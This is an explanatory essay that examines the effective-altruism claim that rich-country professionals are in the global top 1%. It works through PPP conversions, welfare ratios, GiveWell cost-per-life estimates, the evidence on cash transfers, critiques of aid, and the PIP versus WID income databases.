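# "You're in the global top 1%": the global income argument for effective giving

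## What is the argument, and how does its arithmetic work?

The global income argument is a case for charitable giving addressed to ordinary professionals in rich countries. It comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. The argument is that an unremarkable American or German salary is very high by world standards, so a tenth of it can do a great deal for people who have almost nothing. Its best-known current version is in the career guide of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. One chapter, *3 evidence-based ways anyone can have a real impact*, reports that as of 2024 a person with $70,000 a year after tax and no children is in the richest 1% of the world's people. An income of $20,000 is enough for the richest 10%.

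Someone in the global top 1% has an income percentile above 99, meaning that more than 99 of every 100 people have a lower income. To compare the incomes of a Kenyan farmer and an American nurse, statisticians first have to express both in one currency. Market exchange rates understate what incomes in poor countries can buy, because rent, haircuts and much food cost less there. Statisticians therefore use purchasing power parity (PPP), a conversion rate that reflects what money buys in each place. They express the converted incomes in international dollars, each of which buys what one US dollar bought in the United States in a stated year.

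The PPP correction is large. In 2018 a dollar traded for about 101 Kenyan shillings on the market, but about 43 shillings bought in Kenya what a dollar bought in the United States. Someone who consumed 29,000 shillings' worth of goods that year was living on $287 at the market rate and $683 at PPP. Adjusted for US inflation to early 2023, the PPP figure is a little over $800, which is how 80,000 Hours gets its figure of about $800 a year for the Kenyans in its example. That figure already accounts for Kenya's lower food and rent prices. Some readers object that nobody could survive in the United States on $800 a year, and 80,000 Hours partly agrees, replying that people on such incomes often do die as a result.

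### Where the argument came from

People were shown their global income rank before effective altruism existed. In 2003 the London agency Poke built the Global Rich List, a website that converted a visitor's salary into a global rank. Poke timed the launch to a G8 summit, according to Design Week's *Poke redesigns the Global Rich List*. The reporter for UK Fundraising's *Globalrichlist.com raises funds for CARE* (2003) ranked in the top 0.892%. The site then calculated the visitor's hourly pay and suggested donating that amount to the aid agency CARE. The site raised £3,032.82 in its first month.

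Giving What We Can, founded by the philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, paired the income ranking with a much larger request. Its members take the 10% Pledge, a public, non-binding promise to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. When Michigan Public's *How Much Good Can You Do?* (2012) aired, Ord already had calculators online, one for a donor's rank and another for what years of steady giving would achieve. In July 2013 the organisation moved its rankings from 2002 data to 2008 data compiled by the World Bank economist Branko Milanovic. Incomes in developing countries had grown so much between those years that some users dropped from the 99th percentile to the 98th or 97th, which Giving What We Can welcomed as good news in *Just how rich are you?* (2013). Thomas Sittler, a student volunteer, wrote in The Life You Can Save's *You're on the global rich list* that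 a single American on $50,000 who gave away half of it would still be in the top 2%.

MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* (2015) combined the parts of the argument, using a graph of world income that is almost flat for most of humanity and rises steeply at the right-hand edge, where the reader is. The threshold for the top 1% was then $52,000, according to the passage quoted in The Irish Times' *Are you part of the 1% but just don't know it?*. MacAskill's *Updated References & Errata* gives $53,000, with sources from March 2025. The book also contains what MacAskill calls the 100x multiplier. According to Giving What We Can's *doing good better review*, this means that an extra $28,000 for an American who already earns $28,000 adds as much wellbeing as an extra $220 for a poor Indian farmer. Dividing $28,000 by $220 gives 127, and MacAskill claims a multiplier of "at least one hundred".

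### The premises

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. You are rich by world standards.
2. Money is worth much more to very poor people than it is to you.
3. Reliable ways exist to get it to them.
4. So you can do great good at small cost to yourself.

The arithmetic depends on how many times richer the donor is than the recipient, not on whether the donor is in the top 1%. For a given income, that ratio is the same whether the donor ranks at the 99th percentile or the 96th. The guide's example donor, an average American graduate with $54,500 a year after tax, falls well short of its $70,000 line for the top 1%. The gap is wide across the whole upper end of the distribution. Our World in Data's *Global inequality is huge* (2025) reports, from World Bank survey data, that the richest tenth of people receive 47.3% of the world's income and the poorest tenth 0.9%,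 so less than 2% of the top tenth's income would double the incomes of the bottom tenth.

The second premise is that this gap in money means a gap in wellbeing. The third is about charities, and it could be false even if the other two are true.

### How 80,000 Hours gets to 68

The average US college graduate, in the guide's figures, can expect about $77,000 a year before tax and $54,500 after it. The recipients are poor Kenyans served by GiveDirectly, a charity that sends people cash through their mobile phones, and they live on about $800. To compare what a dollar does for each, one needs a rule that links income to wellbeing. 80,000 Hours uses a logarithmic one, on which each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing wherever a person starts. In the survey data behind the guide a doubling goes with about half a point of life satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 10. If *y* is income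 and *W* is wellbeing, then

*W* = *a* + *b* ln *y*

where *a* and *b* are constants. The value of one extra dollar is the slope of that curve, *b*/*y*, so it shrinks in proportion to income. Dividing the slope at $800 by the slope at $54,500 gives

(*b*/800) ÷ (*b*/54,500) = 54,500/800 ≈ 68.

A dollar brings the Kenyan recipient an estimated 68 times as much wellbeing as it brings the graduate who gives it up, and this multiple is called the welfare ratio.

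The ratio is right for the marginal dollar, the first one to change hands, but nobody is recommending a gift of one dollar. A tenth of $54,500 is $5,450, which the guide's authors say could double the incomes of seven people (6.8, more exactly). They stop there, but their figures are enough to work out the ratio for the whole gift. Each doubling is worth ln 2, or 0.69, to the person who gets it, while the donor, who keeps nine tenths, loses ln(1/0.9), or 0.105. The ratio is then

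6.8 × 0.69 ÷ 0.105 ≈ 45.

The ratio is lower than 68 mainly because, when someone's income rises from $800 to $1,600, the last dollar is worth half as much to them as the first. If the same gift were spread thinly over many more people, the ratio would approach 65.

A second, larger correction raises the ratio. The $800 is in PPP dollars, but a donation is converted at the market exchange rate. On the 2018 figures above, one market dollar bought about 2.4 PPP dollars' worth of goods in Kenya. Some of the money also goes on running the charity, and about $8 of every $10 reaches recipients, according to Our World in Data. With both adjustments, the graduate's $5,450 doubles about 13 incomes instead of seven, and the ratio rises to about 85 for the whole gift and about 130 for the marginal dollar. For a gift of this size, the published ratio of 68 is therefore too high if one donated dollar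 counts as one PPP dollar, as the guide assumes, but too low once the exchange rate is corrected.

These figures are too uncertain to report to two significant digits. 80,000 Hours would be surprised if its estimate of recipients' living standards were off by more than a factor of five, but that margin allows a marginal ratio from 14 to 340. The central figure has some support from *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024) by GiveWell, the charity evaluator on which most of this literature relies. It puts Kenyan recipients at $652 a year in 2017 international dollars, or roughly $800 in early-2023 money. Recipients in Malawi and Mozambique are poorer, at $470 and $450.

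The shape of the curve matters even more. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to income raised to some power *η*, the logarithmic rule is the case *η* = 1, and the marginal ratio is 68 to the power *η*. That is about 8 if *η* is 0.5 and about 560 if it is 1.5. The survey data behind the rule are also correlations, as the guide acknowledges in a footnote, and people in richer and poorer households differ in many ways besides money. Still, premise 2 only requires that the ratio not be close to 1, and only a very flat curve would bring it that low.

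The logarithmic rule has a less obvious consequence for the words "small cost". Giving up a tenth of one's income costs the graduate about 0.08 of a point of life satisfaction, and on this rule it would cost a Kenyan farmer exactly the same. Being rich does not make a tenth easier to part with. It makes the tenth larger, and so able to pay for more doublings at the other end. (One can of course doubt that a farmer on $800 would lose so little, but that is a doubt about the rule.)

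### More than two lives a year?

The guide calls cash the "bare minimum" and makes the stronger claim that the same graduate could save more than two lives every year, and over 80 in a career, by giving a tenth of their income to the Malaria Consortium, a charity that distributes preventive malaria medicine.

This calculation switches from the donor's take-home pay to their pre-tax salary without notice. The cash calculation used a tenth of take-home pay, $5,450. Saving two lives a year at $3,000 each would cost $6,000, so the tenth must now come from the pre-tax salary, and $7,700 divided by $3,000 does give 2.6 lives. A tenth of take-home pay would save 1.8. Tax relief on donations would narrow the gap for some donors.

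The $3,000 is also a favourable choice. 80,000 Hours presents it as what GiveWell's top charities can achieve on average, but its footnote gives a typical range of $3,000 to $5,000. The $3,000 comes from a worked example that GiveWell (2024) published for one grant in Nigeria, which shows why a $7 treatment does not save a life for $7. At $1.37 per monthly course, $3,000 pays for 2,189 courses, enough to protect 498 children through the malaria season. Without the medicine, about 4.1 children in the area would die of malaria in a year, 2.9 of them during the season. These figures include older children, since treating the young reduces transmission. The medicine prevents an estimated 46% of the seasonal deaths, or 1.3. GiveWell lowers this to 1.0 because it expects other funders to respond by moving some of their money elsewhere. It warns that this grant may be better than its average one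 and that costs will probably rise. Its usual range at the time was $3,000 to $5,500 per life saved.

The current figures come from GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, and are averages over grants from 2022 to 2024. The last two columns show the graduate's gift divided by these figures.

| Programme | Cost per life saved | Lives a year from $7,700 | Lives a year from $5,450 |
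|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Malaria medicine | $4,000 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $4,500 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Malaria nets | $5,500 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

"More than two lives" therefore holds only for vitamin A, and only on pre-tax pay. For the Malaria Consortium, the charity the guide names, it is no longer true on either pre-tax or take-home pay. For someone who gives a tenth of take-home pay, a fairer summary is between one and one and a half lives a year, or 40 to 60 over a forty-year career. Giving What We Can is already more cautious than its sister organisation, using $5,000 per child and promising one life a year in *We should’ve done it in 1955*.

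The cost of saving a life varies between grants. GiveWell (2021) describes two grants for malaria medicine, both made in March 2024, that worked out at about $3,500 per life saved in the Nigerian state of Borno and $6,500 in Togo. An extra donation funds the next option on the list, which is usually slightly less cost-effective than those already funded. GiveWell also doesn't want its estimates taken literally. They depend on thin data and on judgments about how to weigh a life against extra income, and GiveWell (2017) describes errors it found in 2011 that had made another organization's published estimate wrong by a factor of about 100. An error that large would affect the argument, but the difference between $3,000 and $5,500 affects very little beyond the guide's headline.

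### Does cash work?

GiveDirectly's main programme sends a household about $1,000, once, with no conditions. Researchers have tested it unusually often for a charity programme, and have tested cash transfers in general even more. A meta-analysis by Crosta and colleagues, summarised by Our World in Data, covers 72 randomised trials of unconditional transfers in low- and middle-income countries. Recipients ate better, owned more, earned more and reported better mental health, and more of their children were in school. Hours worked and stunting did not clearly change. The trials provide almost no support for the common worry that poor people will spend the money on alcohol.

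GiveWell re-examined GiveDirectly's programme in 2024 and concluded that it does three to four times as much good per dollar as it had previously thought. The largest reason was money reaching the recipients' neighbours. Egger and colleagues had studied a distribution to 10,500 households in western Kenya and found that each dollar produced about $2.50 of local economic activity, while prices rose only 0.1%. GiveWell discounted this result because four other studies of GiveDirectly found no such spillovers or slightly negative ones, and because the estimate is imprecise. The researchers could rule out a multiplier of 1 or less only at the 10% level. GiveWell valued the benefits to neighbours at 60–70% of the benefits to recipients, whereas the Kenyan result at face value would imply about 180%.

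GiveWell's model also offers a check on the welfare ratio. *GiveDirectly's Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) estimates that $1 million spent in Rwanda gives recipients the equivalent of doubling one person's consumption for 5,736 years. For the graduate's $5,450, that is about 31 years, compared with the 13 derived above for Kenya, and it would put the ratio for the whole gift near 200 before counting any neighbours. Rwandan recipients are poorer, and GiveWell assumes that they invest part of the money and go on benefiting for ten years. How long the gains last is one of the things it is least sure about, but its more detailed model still suggests a ratio higher than 68.

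In the same part of Kenya, TIME (2026) reports, infant deaths fell by 48% and deaths under five by 45% in households that received cash. GiveWell halved the effect on under-fives in its model because the results were preliminary, the mechanism was unclear, and the full effect would have put these families' child death rate a third below the Kenyan average although they were poorer than average. A trial six times larger is under way in Malawi. Even the full effect would not make untargeted cash a cheap way to save lives. GiveWell estimates that $1 million reaches about 450 young children, of whom about 23 would otherwise die, so preventing nearly half of those deaths would cost around $100,000 each. GiveDirectly accepts that its programmes will always cost more per life saved than the best health programmes, and it has planned a pilot for pregnant women, where cash might save the most lives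 per dollar.

The guide's estimate that GiveWell's top charities are about 10 times as effective as GiveDirectly is also out of date. GiveWell now rates GiveDirectly at 30–40% of the value of GiveWell's own marginal grant, which makes that grant roughly three times as valuable. The gap is larger for the average grant. GiveWell estimates that its 2025 grants averaged 16 times its old benchmark, while GiveDirectly scores three to four times that benchmark. Both gaps are smaller than the guide's, so GiveDirectly, the guide's "bare minimum", compares better with GiveWell's other options than the guide estimated.

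### The aid sceptics

Several well-known economists dispute Premise 3 because they think aid has mostly failed. William Easterly argued in *The White Man's Burden* that large, top-down plans do not deliver what they promise. Dambisa Moyo went further in *Dead Aid*, arguing that most aid does harm. 80,000 Hours replies that neither of them rejects all aid. Easterly ends by asking donors to get vaccines, antibiotics, fertiliser and other "obvious goods" to the poorest people, and Moyo says her case does not cover "emergency and charity-based aid".

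The answer works against Easterly's criticism. He objects to grand plans and missing feedback, and a malaria programme that measures the death rate is close to what he asks for. Cash goes further, since it leaves the planning to the recipient. Moyo's exemption gives weaker support, because leaving a kind of aid out of her argument does not mean she endorses it.

The guide's chapter doesn't reply to Angus Deaton, whose objection does apply to health charities. Deaton, who won the Nobel prize in economics later that year, was responding to the philosopher Peter Singer in a 2015 *Boston Review* forum on effective altruism. He argued that a population's long-run health requires a government that depends on its citizens and has to answer to them, and that outside money weakens this dependence even when it buys something good. His example was Rwanda, where in his view success in keeping children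 alive had earned an undemocratic government the support of foreign donors. He thought trials cannot settle the matter because they compare villages with and without a programme, while any damage would be to the state that governs both.

That last point is correct. GiveWell's model does account for other funders, including governments, spending less when donors spend more; this adjustment took 1.3 lives down to 1.0 in Nigeria. It has no comparable term for a government becoming less accountable. But Deaton doesn't estimate the harm either, and his worry applies to some kinds of aid more than others. Official aid that pays for a large part of a state's budget may well change how the state behaves. It is harder to see how a transfer to a widow's phone or a few thousand courses of malaria medicine would, though at a large enough scale the medicine could relieve a health ministry of a duty that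 voters ought to hold it to. For one donor deciding what to do with $5,450, the political harm would have to be very large to outweigh saving a child's life. The objection is stronger against a movement that hopes to persuade millions of people to give.

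## Are professionals in rich countries really in the global top 1%?

Some are. In the household surveys behind Giving What We Can's calculator, a single American with $70,000 after tax is at about the 99th percentile. In the World Inequality Database (WID), which combines surveys with tax records and national accounts, the same person is nearer the 95th. An American who supports a partner and two children on the same after-tax income is probably outside the top 10% in both.

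### From household surveys to a rank

The ranking starts with national surveys that ask a sample of households what they earn or spend. The World Bank collects these surveys in its Poverty and Inequality Platform (PIP), which covers 172 countries. *Global binned distribution 1990-2026* (Mahler, Yonzan and Lakner, 2022) splits each country's population into 1,000 equal groups and gives the average income or consumption per head in each. Each American group contains about 347,000 people. Our World in Data (2026) pools the groups from all countries, ranks them from poorest to richest and interpolates between their averages to find thresholds, such as the income that 99% of people fall below. These thresholds are in 2021 prices, so the last step is to adjust them for inflation.

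Users of Giving What We Can's calculator enter their household's income after tax, and the calculator divides it by the number of people in the household, counting a baby the same as an adult. It then converts the result into international dollars, each worth $1.19 in the United States and about ₹24 in India at 2025 prices. An Indian with ₹480,000 a year therefore has the same rank as an American with $23,800. The calculator always rounds the percentile down.

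The 2026 data are a projection. About 30 countries have had no survey in the past decade, so the World Bank has to extrapolate to include them in world totals.

Earlier versions relied on more guesswork. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours explained in 2017 that the 2008 data behind MacAskill's well-known graph combined World Bank figures for the poorest 80% of people with Branko Milanovic's compilation of surveys for the richest 20%, where the World Bank's data were thought unreliable. By mid-2019 the calculator used a paper by Tomáš Hellebrandt and Paolo Mauro, which had estimates for 2013 and a forecast for 2035. The archived notes to Giving What We Can's *How Rich Am I?* describe estimating 2019 incomes by drawing a straight line between the two years, then adding 13.4% for inflation. Because growth tends to compound, Giving What We Can expected the straight line to overstate 2019 incomes and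 so rank users slightly too low. Giving What We Can's *How Rich Am I Methodology* records the switch to PIP data in 2025.

The threshold for the top 1% has risen. An older figure was $58,000, Giving What We Can's homepage, *Turn your income into outcomes*, gave about $65,000 in October 2025, and the 80,000 Hours guide now gives $70,000. Inflation and real growth both raise the threshold, so a figure is hard to interpret without its year.

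### The rival figures

According to Our World in Data's *Economic Inequality*, the median person in the PIP data lives on about $290 a month in 2026, and the top tenth starts at about $55 a day. At 2025 prices, that is roughly $4,200 and $24,000 a year, so the guide's figure of $20,000 for the top tenth is a little out of date.

WID's thresholds are far higher, though their units need checking. *World Inequality Report 2026* (Gómez-Carrera, Chancel and colleagues, 2025) puts the threshold for the top tenth at €65,500 per adult and for the top 1% at €250,300. *World Inequality Report 2026 Technical Notes for Figures and Tables* (Andreescu, Brassac and colleagues, 2025) also labels the amounts as PPP euros, but the online chapter, World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality*, prints the same numbers with dollar signs, and both can't be right. WID's average American income is €47,359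 per head in the report and about $72,000 per head in Our World in Data's figures, so a PPP euro is worth about $1.50.

The report's totals suggest that the dollar signs are correct. It puts world income at about €14,000 per person, which is about €20,500 per adult, since 5.6 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people are adults. But it also says that the top tenth averages 159,300 and receives 53% of all income, which implies an average of about 30,000 per adult. That is 1.5 times too high for euros and about right for dollars. The report also gives the monthly figure for the top 1% as 21,860, but 250,300 divided by 12 is 20,858, so one digit is probably a misprint.

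| | PIP (per head, after tax) | WID (per adult, before tax) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $4,200 | $14,473 |
| Top tenth starts at | $24,000 | $65,500 |
| Top 1% starts at | $70,000 | $250,300 |

The WID median in the table comes from the series that Spiteri and colleagues used in an experiment on telling people their rank. Price years differ slightly between the cells, but this matters little here. WID's figures are roughly three times PIP's at every level. Adding billionaires missed by surveys would hardly move the median, so this common explanation doesn't account for the gap there.

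### Why the two databases disagree

Two accounting choices explain most of the gap. First, PIP is meant to measure income after tax, while the main WID series measures it before income tax. For the guide's average graduate, who pays 29% in tax, using pre-tax income makes the figure 1.4 times as high. Second, PIP divides a household's income among all its members, while WID splits it between the adults in a couple and leaves out the children. The world has 8.2 billion people and 5.6 billion adults, so leaving out children makes the average nearly 1.5 times as high. Together, the two choices double the figures.

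Much of the rest comes from what counts as income. WID's researchers set out to distribute all national income, including amounts that never reach anyone's bank account. They assign companies' retained profits to shareholders and credit homeowners with the rent they would otherwise pay. Gómez-Carrera and colleagues describe their main measure as close to what many people see on their paychecks, though paychecks show neither of these items. WID's post-tax series also adds the value of public services such as schools, hospitals and defence to people's incomes. The thresholds come from the pre-tax series, which neither adds these services nor subtracts the income taxes that help pay for them. PIP subtracts the taxes but also leaves out the services.

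Surveys capture the very rich poorly, which mainly affects estimates at the top of the distribution. Very rich people are few, often decline to take part, and under-report investment and business income when they do. If PIP counts too few people above $70,000, the true threshold for the top 1% is higher, and the calculator ranks its users too high. Surveys also miss some of the very poorest, including people without a fixed address and those in war zones, but counting them would barely change the upper thresholds.

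PIP also ranks professionals in rich countries somewhat too high because it mixes two kinds of survey. Surveys in rich countries mostly measure income, while those in most poor and middle-income countries measure consumption. Well-off families save part of what they earn, so a prosperous household in Vietnam looks poorer in PIP than it would if the survey had measured income. Our World in Data cites World Bank research on countries with both kinds of data, in which the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, was about 13% higher for income than for consumption.

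WID corrects for these problems, but its corrections often rest on assumptions. For most African countries, its researchers estimate income from consumption surveys, using the relationship between the two in a handful of countries. For most of the Middle East, they adjust surveys using tax data from Lebanon alone. Even in the United States, about 40% of national income does not appear in individual tax data, and economists who work from the same records disagree about who receives it. WID's team calls its series "imperfect and provisional".

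PIP's definition of income suits an argument about giving better than WID's, because people can't donate a tenth of the profits a company has retained or of the rent they save by owning their home. WID's broader measure is better for studying how much of an economy the richest control. However, PIP's rankings rely on surveys, which measure the top 1% least accurately.

### Partners, children and shared rent

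Household size can change a person's rank more than the choice of database. The published thresholds are enough to estimate ranks between them, because high incomes roughly follow a Pareto curve, on which the share of people above an income *y* falls as a fixed power of *y*:

share above *y* = 10% × (*T* / *y*)^*α*

Here *T* is the threshold for the top tenth, and *α* is about 2.2 for PIP and 1.7 for WID. The estimates below use the guide's 29% tax rate to convert after-tax income to pre-tax income.

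| Household and its income after tax | Per head, after tax | Rank in PIP | Per adult, before tax | Rank in WID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single graduate, $54,500 | $54,500 | top 2% | $77,000 | top 8% |
| Single person, $70,000 | $70,000 | top 1% | $98,600 | top 5% |
| Couple, two children, $140,000 | $35,000 | top 5% | $98,600 | top 5% |
| Couple, two children, $70,000 | $17,500 | below top 10% | $49,300 | below top 10% |

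The WID ranks are slightly too low because they count only salaries and leave out items such as imputed rent. Even so, the two databases give nearly the same results for families with children. Their results differ for single people, the group the guide's headline describes. The headline says "don't have kids" but doesn't mention partners. A childless person who earns $70,000 and lives with someone who earns nothing has $35,000 per head, half the amount needed to be in the top 1%.

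One percent of humanity is about 82 million people, including children. Even if half of them were American, they would be only about one American in eight. Most Americans who earn $70,000 aren't among them, because the threshold is $70,000 after tax for each member of a household, so a family of four needs $280,000. This answers the common objection that far too many Americans earn $70,000 for it to be a top-1% income.

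Dividing by the number of people ignores the costs a household shares, such as that of a kitchen. Many statisticians instead use an equivalence scale, which allows for shared costs. The Luxembourg Income Study, a database of harmonised surveys, divides household income by the square root of household size. On that scale, the family with $140,000 has the living standard of a single person on $140,000 ÷ √4 = $70,000, twice its income per head. The scale used in official British statistics, whose weights appear in the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Why net income?*, gives $67,000 if both children are under 14 and about $56,500 if both are 14 or over. The choice of scale is partly arbitrary, and Doorley, Duggan and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalisation (once again)*, call the scales in use "largely ad-hoc".

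The family of four's adjusted income of $70,000 doesn't show whether they are in the global top 1%, because the $70,000 threshold is unadjusted. A fair comparison would apply the scale to every household in the world. This would raise the incomes of large households most, and poor households tend to be larger. The Luxembourg study applies one scale throughout, but it covers only 52 countries, few of them poor, so it can't provide a world ranking.

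Adjusting for shared household costs also narrows the gap between donor and recipient. The guide's typical cash recipient, a Kenyan widow named Grace, lives with four children. At $800 each, the household has $4,000, which the square-root scale treats as equivalent to about $1,800 for someone living alone. A single graduate on $54,500 is then 30 times richer than Grace instead of 68. This adjustment is probably too large, because very poor families spend most of their money on food, which they can't share the way they share a roof.

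### How far to trust purchasing power parity

Both databases convert incomes at PPP, so it is wrong to say that global rankings ignore the cost of living, though this is the most common complaint about them. The better complaint is that PPP adjusts for the cost of living imperfectly.

To compare prices, statisticians need goods that people buy in both places, and rural Kenya and Switzerland have few in common. The cheapest options in a poor country may not exist in a rich one. An American can't legally rent the kind of one-room house without water or wiring that a Kenyan family might live in, so a very small income buys less in America than PPP implies. The economist Robert Allen addressed this problem by pricing the cheapest basket that would meet basic needs in each country. In 2018 Angus Deaton used Allen's results to argue that $4 a day in the United States was comparable to $1.90, then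 the World Bank's poverty line, in India. By that ratio, Grace's $800 is comparable to $1,700 in America.

This would halve the gap between the graduate and Grace but hardly change the graduate's rank, since someone on $1,700 is still far below the top tenth. The errors that could change that rank are in the incomes of well-off people in large middle-income countries, and they can be big. Wiblin describes how the World Bank's 2005 revision of its PPP rates cut China's measured GDP by 40%, and how a 2014 revision, based on 2011 prices, raised it again.

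PPP rates are also national averages, so the calculator treats $70,000 in Manhattan and $70,000 in rural Mississippi as the same income. Wiblin had never seen a global dataset correct for this and wasn't sure that one should, because living in an expensive city is partly something people choose to spend money on. That reasoning is fairer to a lawyer who likes New York than to a nurse whose job and parents are there.

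Ranking countries by how many workers their richest 1% could each afford to hire reverses the usual order. Segal and Moatsos (2022), in *Elite incomes around the world*, calculate this number by dividing the disposable income of a country's richest 1% by the cost of employing a worker there on the median wage. For example, Sweden's top 1% have $178,000 each at PPP and Mexico's have $107,000, but the Mexicans could each hire 21 full-time workers and the Swedes 3.7. More generally, in 2019 the top 1% in the 27 richest countries averaged $266,000 and could hire 6.9 workers, while those in the 81 poorest averaged $62,700 and could hire 11.9.

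This helps to explain why someone in the global top 1% may not feel rich. An American on $70,000 cleans their own bathroom, while a Mexican with the same purchasing power may well employ someone to do it. Cheap labour makes life at the top of a poor country more comfortable than PPP suggests. It matters less for how much good a donation can do, since the donor's money buys medicine or is given as cash in Kenya rather than paying for American labour.

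### What holds in every dataset

Wiblin wrote his 2017 post in response to doubts like these. A reader had pointed out that the polling company Gallup put the world's median income at $9,733, while the data behind the guide's graph put it at $1,272. But Gallup's figure was for whole households, and its per-person figure was $2,920. Part of the remaining difference came from tax and part from economic growth between the surveys. Wiblin concluded that three claims held in every estimate 80,000 Hours had seen: the richest people are many times richer than the poor, many people live in severe absolute poverty, and professionals in countries like the United States are usually in the top 5% and sometimes in the top 1%.

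The claim about the gap between rich and poor still holds in every source. In WID, the average income of the top tenth is 31 times that of the bottom half. Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality* measures consumption, which narrows the gap, but still finds a ratio of 18 in 2025. The claim about absolute poverty holds too, though the databases aren't independent evidence for it, because WID's figures for most of Africa also start from household consumption surveys.

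The claim about professionals is true in PIP for people without dependants, but in the current WID figures it holds only for some. By the Pareto estimate above, the top 5% in WID starts at about $98,000 per adult before tax. Many lawyers and software engineers earn that much, but many teachers don't, and the average American graduate earns $77,000. It would be safer to say that a single graduate is in the top tenth, which would barely weaken the argument for giving.

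The guide also mixes sources when it estimates that the richest tenth of people would raise $5 trillion a year by giving a tenth of their income. 80,000 Hours applies the top tenth's 52% share of world income, which an earlier World Inequality Report measured at PPP, to a world GDP of about $100 trillion at market exchange rates. The top tenth's share would be higher than 52% at market rates, so the estimate is too low in this respect. Using PPP throughout, the 2026 report's figures give 556 million adults × $159,300 × 10%, or about $8.9 trillion. However, this counts income before tax, including retained profits. A tenth of the after-tax income that PIP measures is closer to $4 trillion, based on the same Pareto curve as before.

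The guide's $5 trillion falls between these figures, though its method doesn't justify it. The lower figure would not quite cover everything on the guide's spending list, which costs just under $4.5 trillion and includes doubling the world's research spending and a trip to Mars. It is about sixty times the $67 billion a year that the guide cites as the cost of ending extreme poverty.

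## Is global rank a reason to give, and does hearing it make people give more?

A high global rank is only indirect evidence that someone should give, because the argument's arithmetic depends on the ratio between the donor's income and the recipient's. If everyone outside the poorest tenth of humanity earned slightly more than the American graduate on $54,500, the graduate would rank much lower, but a tenth of their pay would still double the same number of Kenyan incomes. If the top 1% earned only 5% more than everyone else, being in the top 1% would be no reason to give.

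Global rank is a rough guide to what someone can spare. Giving What We Can's calculator uses income and household size, but not rent, debts or savings. Two graduates with the same pay and household size get the same rank even if one owns a flat outright and the other is repaying loans and supporting a parent.

Giving What We Can has partly conceded the point by letting members pledge a share of their wealth if that comes to more than a tenth of their income. For people with less to spare, its *Get a personalised pledge recommendation* suggests a trial pledge, such as 5% for a year. In a street interview for its film *Discover How "Rich" You Really Are* (2024), one Londoner said she had a "very hard life" but would help people worse off if she could. Julian Jamison, a health economist in the film, didn't want to judge whether she was right. Hardship is a good reason for a particular person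 to give less, or later, though it doesn't change what a donated dollar does in Kenya.

### A duty or an opportunity?

In his 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Peter Singer argued for a duty to give that doesn't depend on rank. He held that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes, and Singer thought we have the same duty to people far away. On this view, a well-off person who gives nothing is doing something wrong.

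The principle requires giving far more than a tenth. Under the logarithmic rule, a dollar is worth more to the poorer person, so the graduate would have to keep giving until they were nearly as poor as the Kenyans. Singer also offered a weaker version, under which people may stop giving when giving more would mean sacrificing something morally significant.

The 80,000 Hours guide concludes only that its readers *can* do great good at small cost, so someone could accept every premise and still keep the money without contradicting themselves. The claim that readers *should* give requires a moral principle such as Singer's, which can't be derived from income data. Our World in Data also presents global inequality as an "opportunity" for people in rich countries. This language is easier to accept than Singer's, but it doesn't imply that anyone is obliged to give.

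In Giving What We Can's *Member motivations survey*, 124 people who had pledged rated 25 possible motivations. The top two were both about global income inequality, one describing it as a responsibility to help and the other as an opportunity. Almost half of the members put the responsibility among their three main motivations, nearly twice as many as chose the opportunity. But the opportunity had a higher average rating, because a few members rated the responsibility very low.

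### Who are the "1%"?

Giving What We Can has used its homepage to tell people who earn about $65,000 after tax, "You are the top 1% globally". Most readers will know "the 1%" from the Occupy protests of 2011, where it meant people rich enough to influence wages, taxes and laws. A software engineer on $70,000 has no such influence. Using the same label for both can shift attention from who sets the rules of the world economy to what the engineer does with their salary.

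The philosopher Amia Srinivasan complained more broadly that MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* leaves out politics. In a passage from her 2015 review, *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, quoted by e-flux under the same title, she writes that the book "sidesteps any diagnosis" of what causes global inequality and uses the word "oppression" just once.

One reply is that donors can also fund political change. In Zurich, about 70% of voters backed a measure to spend up to 1% of the city's tax revenue on global poverty, as Fehr, Mollerstrom and Perez-Truglia note in *Your Place in the World* (2022). The Effective Altruism Foundation started the campaign for it. Our World in Data lists government aid before private giving among the ways to help. In 1981 the main donor countries promised at least 0.15% of national income to the least-developed countries, but in 2022 only Luxembourg, Sweden and Norway gave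 that much. The United States and Britain each gave 0.08%, so keeping the promise would nearly double their aid to these countries.

This answers the claim that the argument leaves individuals with nothing to do except give to charity. It doesn't answer Srinivasan's point about diagnosis, because a donor who wants to change institutions has to know which ones keep people poor. The trouble with the label is easier to fix, since Giving What We Can could tell people how many times the world median their income is, which is closer to what the argument needs.

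### Why rank might persuade people

Most people in rich countries guess their rank too low. In an early version of a survey by the political scientist Gautam Nair, the typical American respondent was in the global top 5% and guessed the top 40%, according to Devpolicy Blog (2016). *Misperceptions of Relative Affluence and Support for International Redistribution* (Nair 2018) put the average error at 27 percentile points and found that Americans overestimated the world's median income by a factor of ten. Germans guessed 15 points too low on average, even though Fehr and colleagues offered them €20 for an answer correct to the nearest percentile. Germans who underestimated their rank within Germany also tended to underestimate it in the world, which suggests that people judge their global rank partly by comparing themselves with those around them.

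Correcting this mistake could matter because people at every income tend to think those above them should do the giving. In *Passing the Buck to the Wealthier*, Berman, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2020) asked 1,022 people what share of income someone on a given salary should donate. For each $10,000 less that respondents earned, they thought a person on $100,000 should donate an extra 1.2 percentage points of income. People also expected to have much more spare money on a higher income than people already earning that income reported having. The link between respondents' relative income and the giving standards they set was consistent but weak, with a correlation of −0.13 across the 13 studies in which the team measured those standards (6,360 participants).

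People are also flexible about what counts as spare money. In another of these experiments, participants thought a couple putting $10,000 a year into uncommitted savings and $2,000 into retirement savings should donate $1,171. When the amounts were swapped, the answer fell to $866, although the couple's income and spending were the same.

Someone who believes that the rich should give has a reason to give more when they learn that they are rich. But they could also decide that the top 5% isn't rich and raise their threshold for being rich again.

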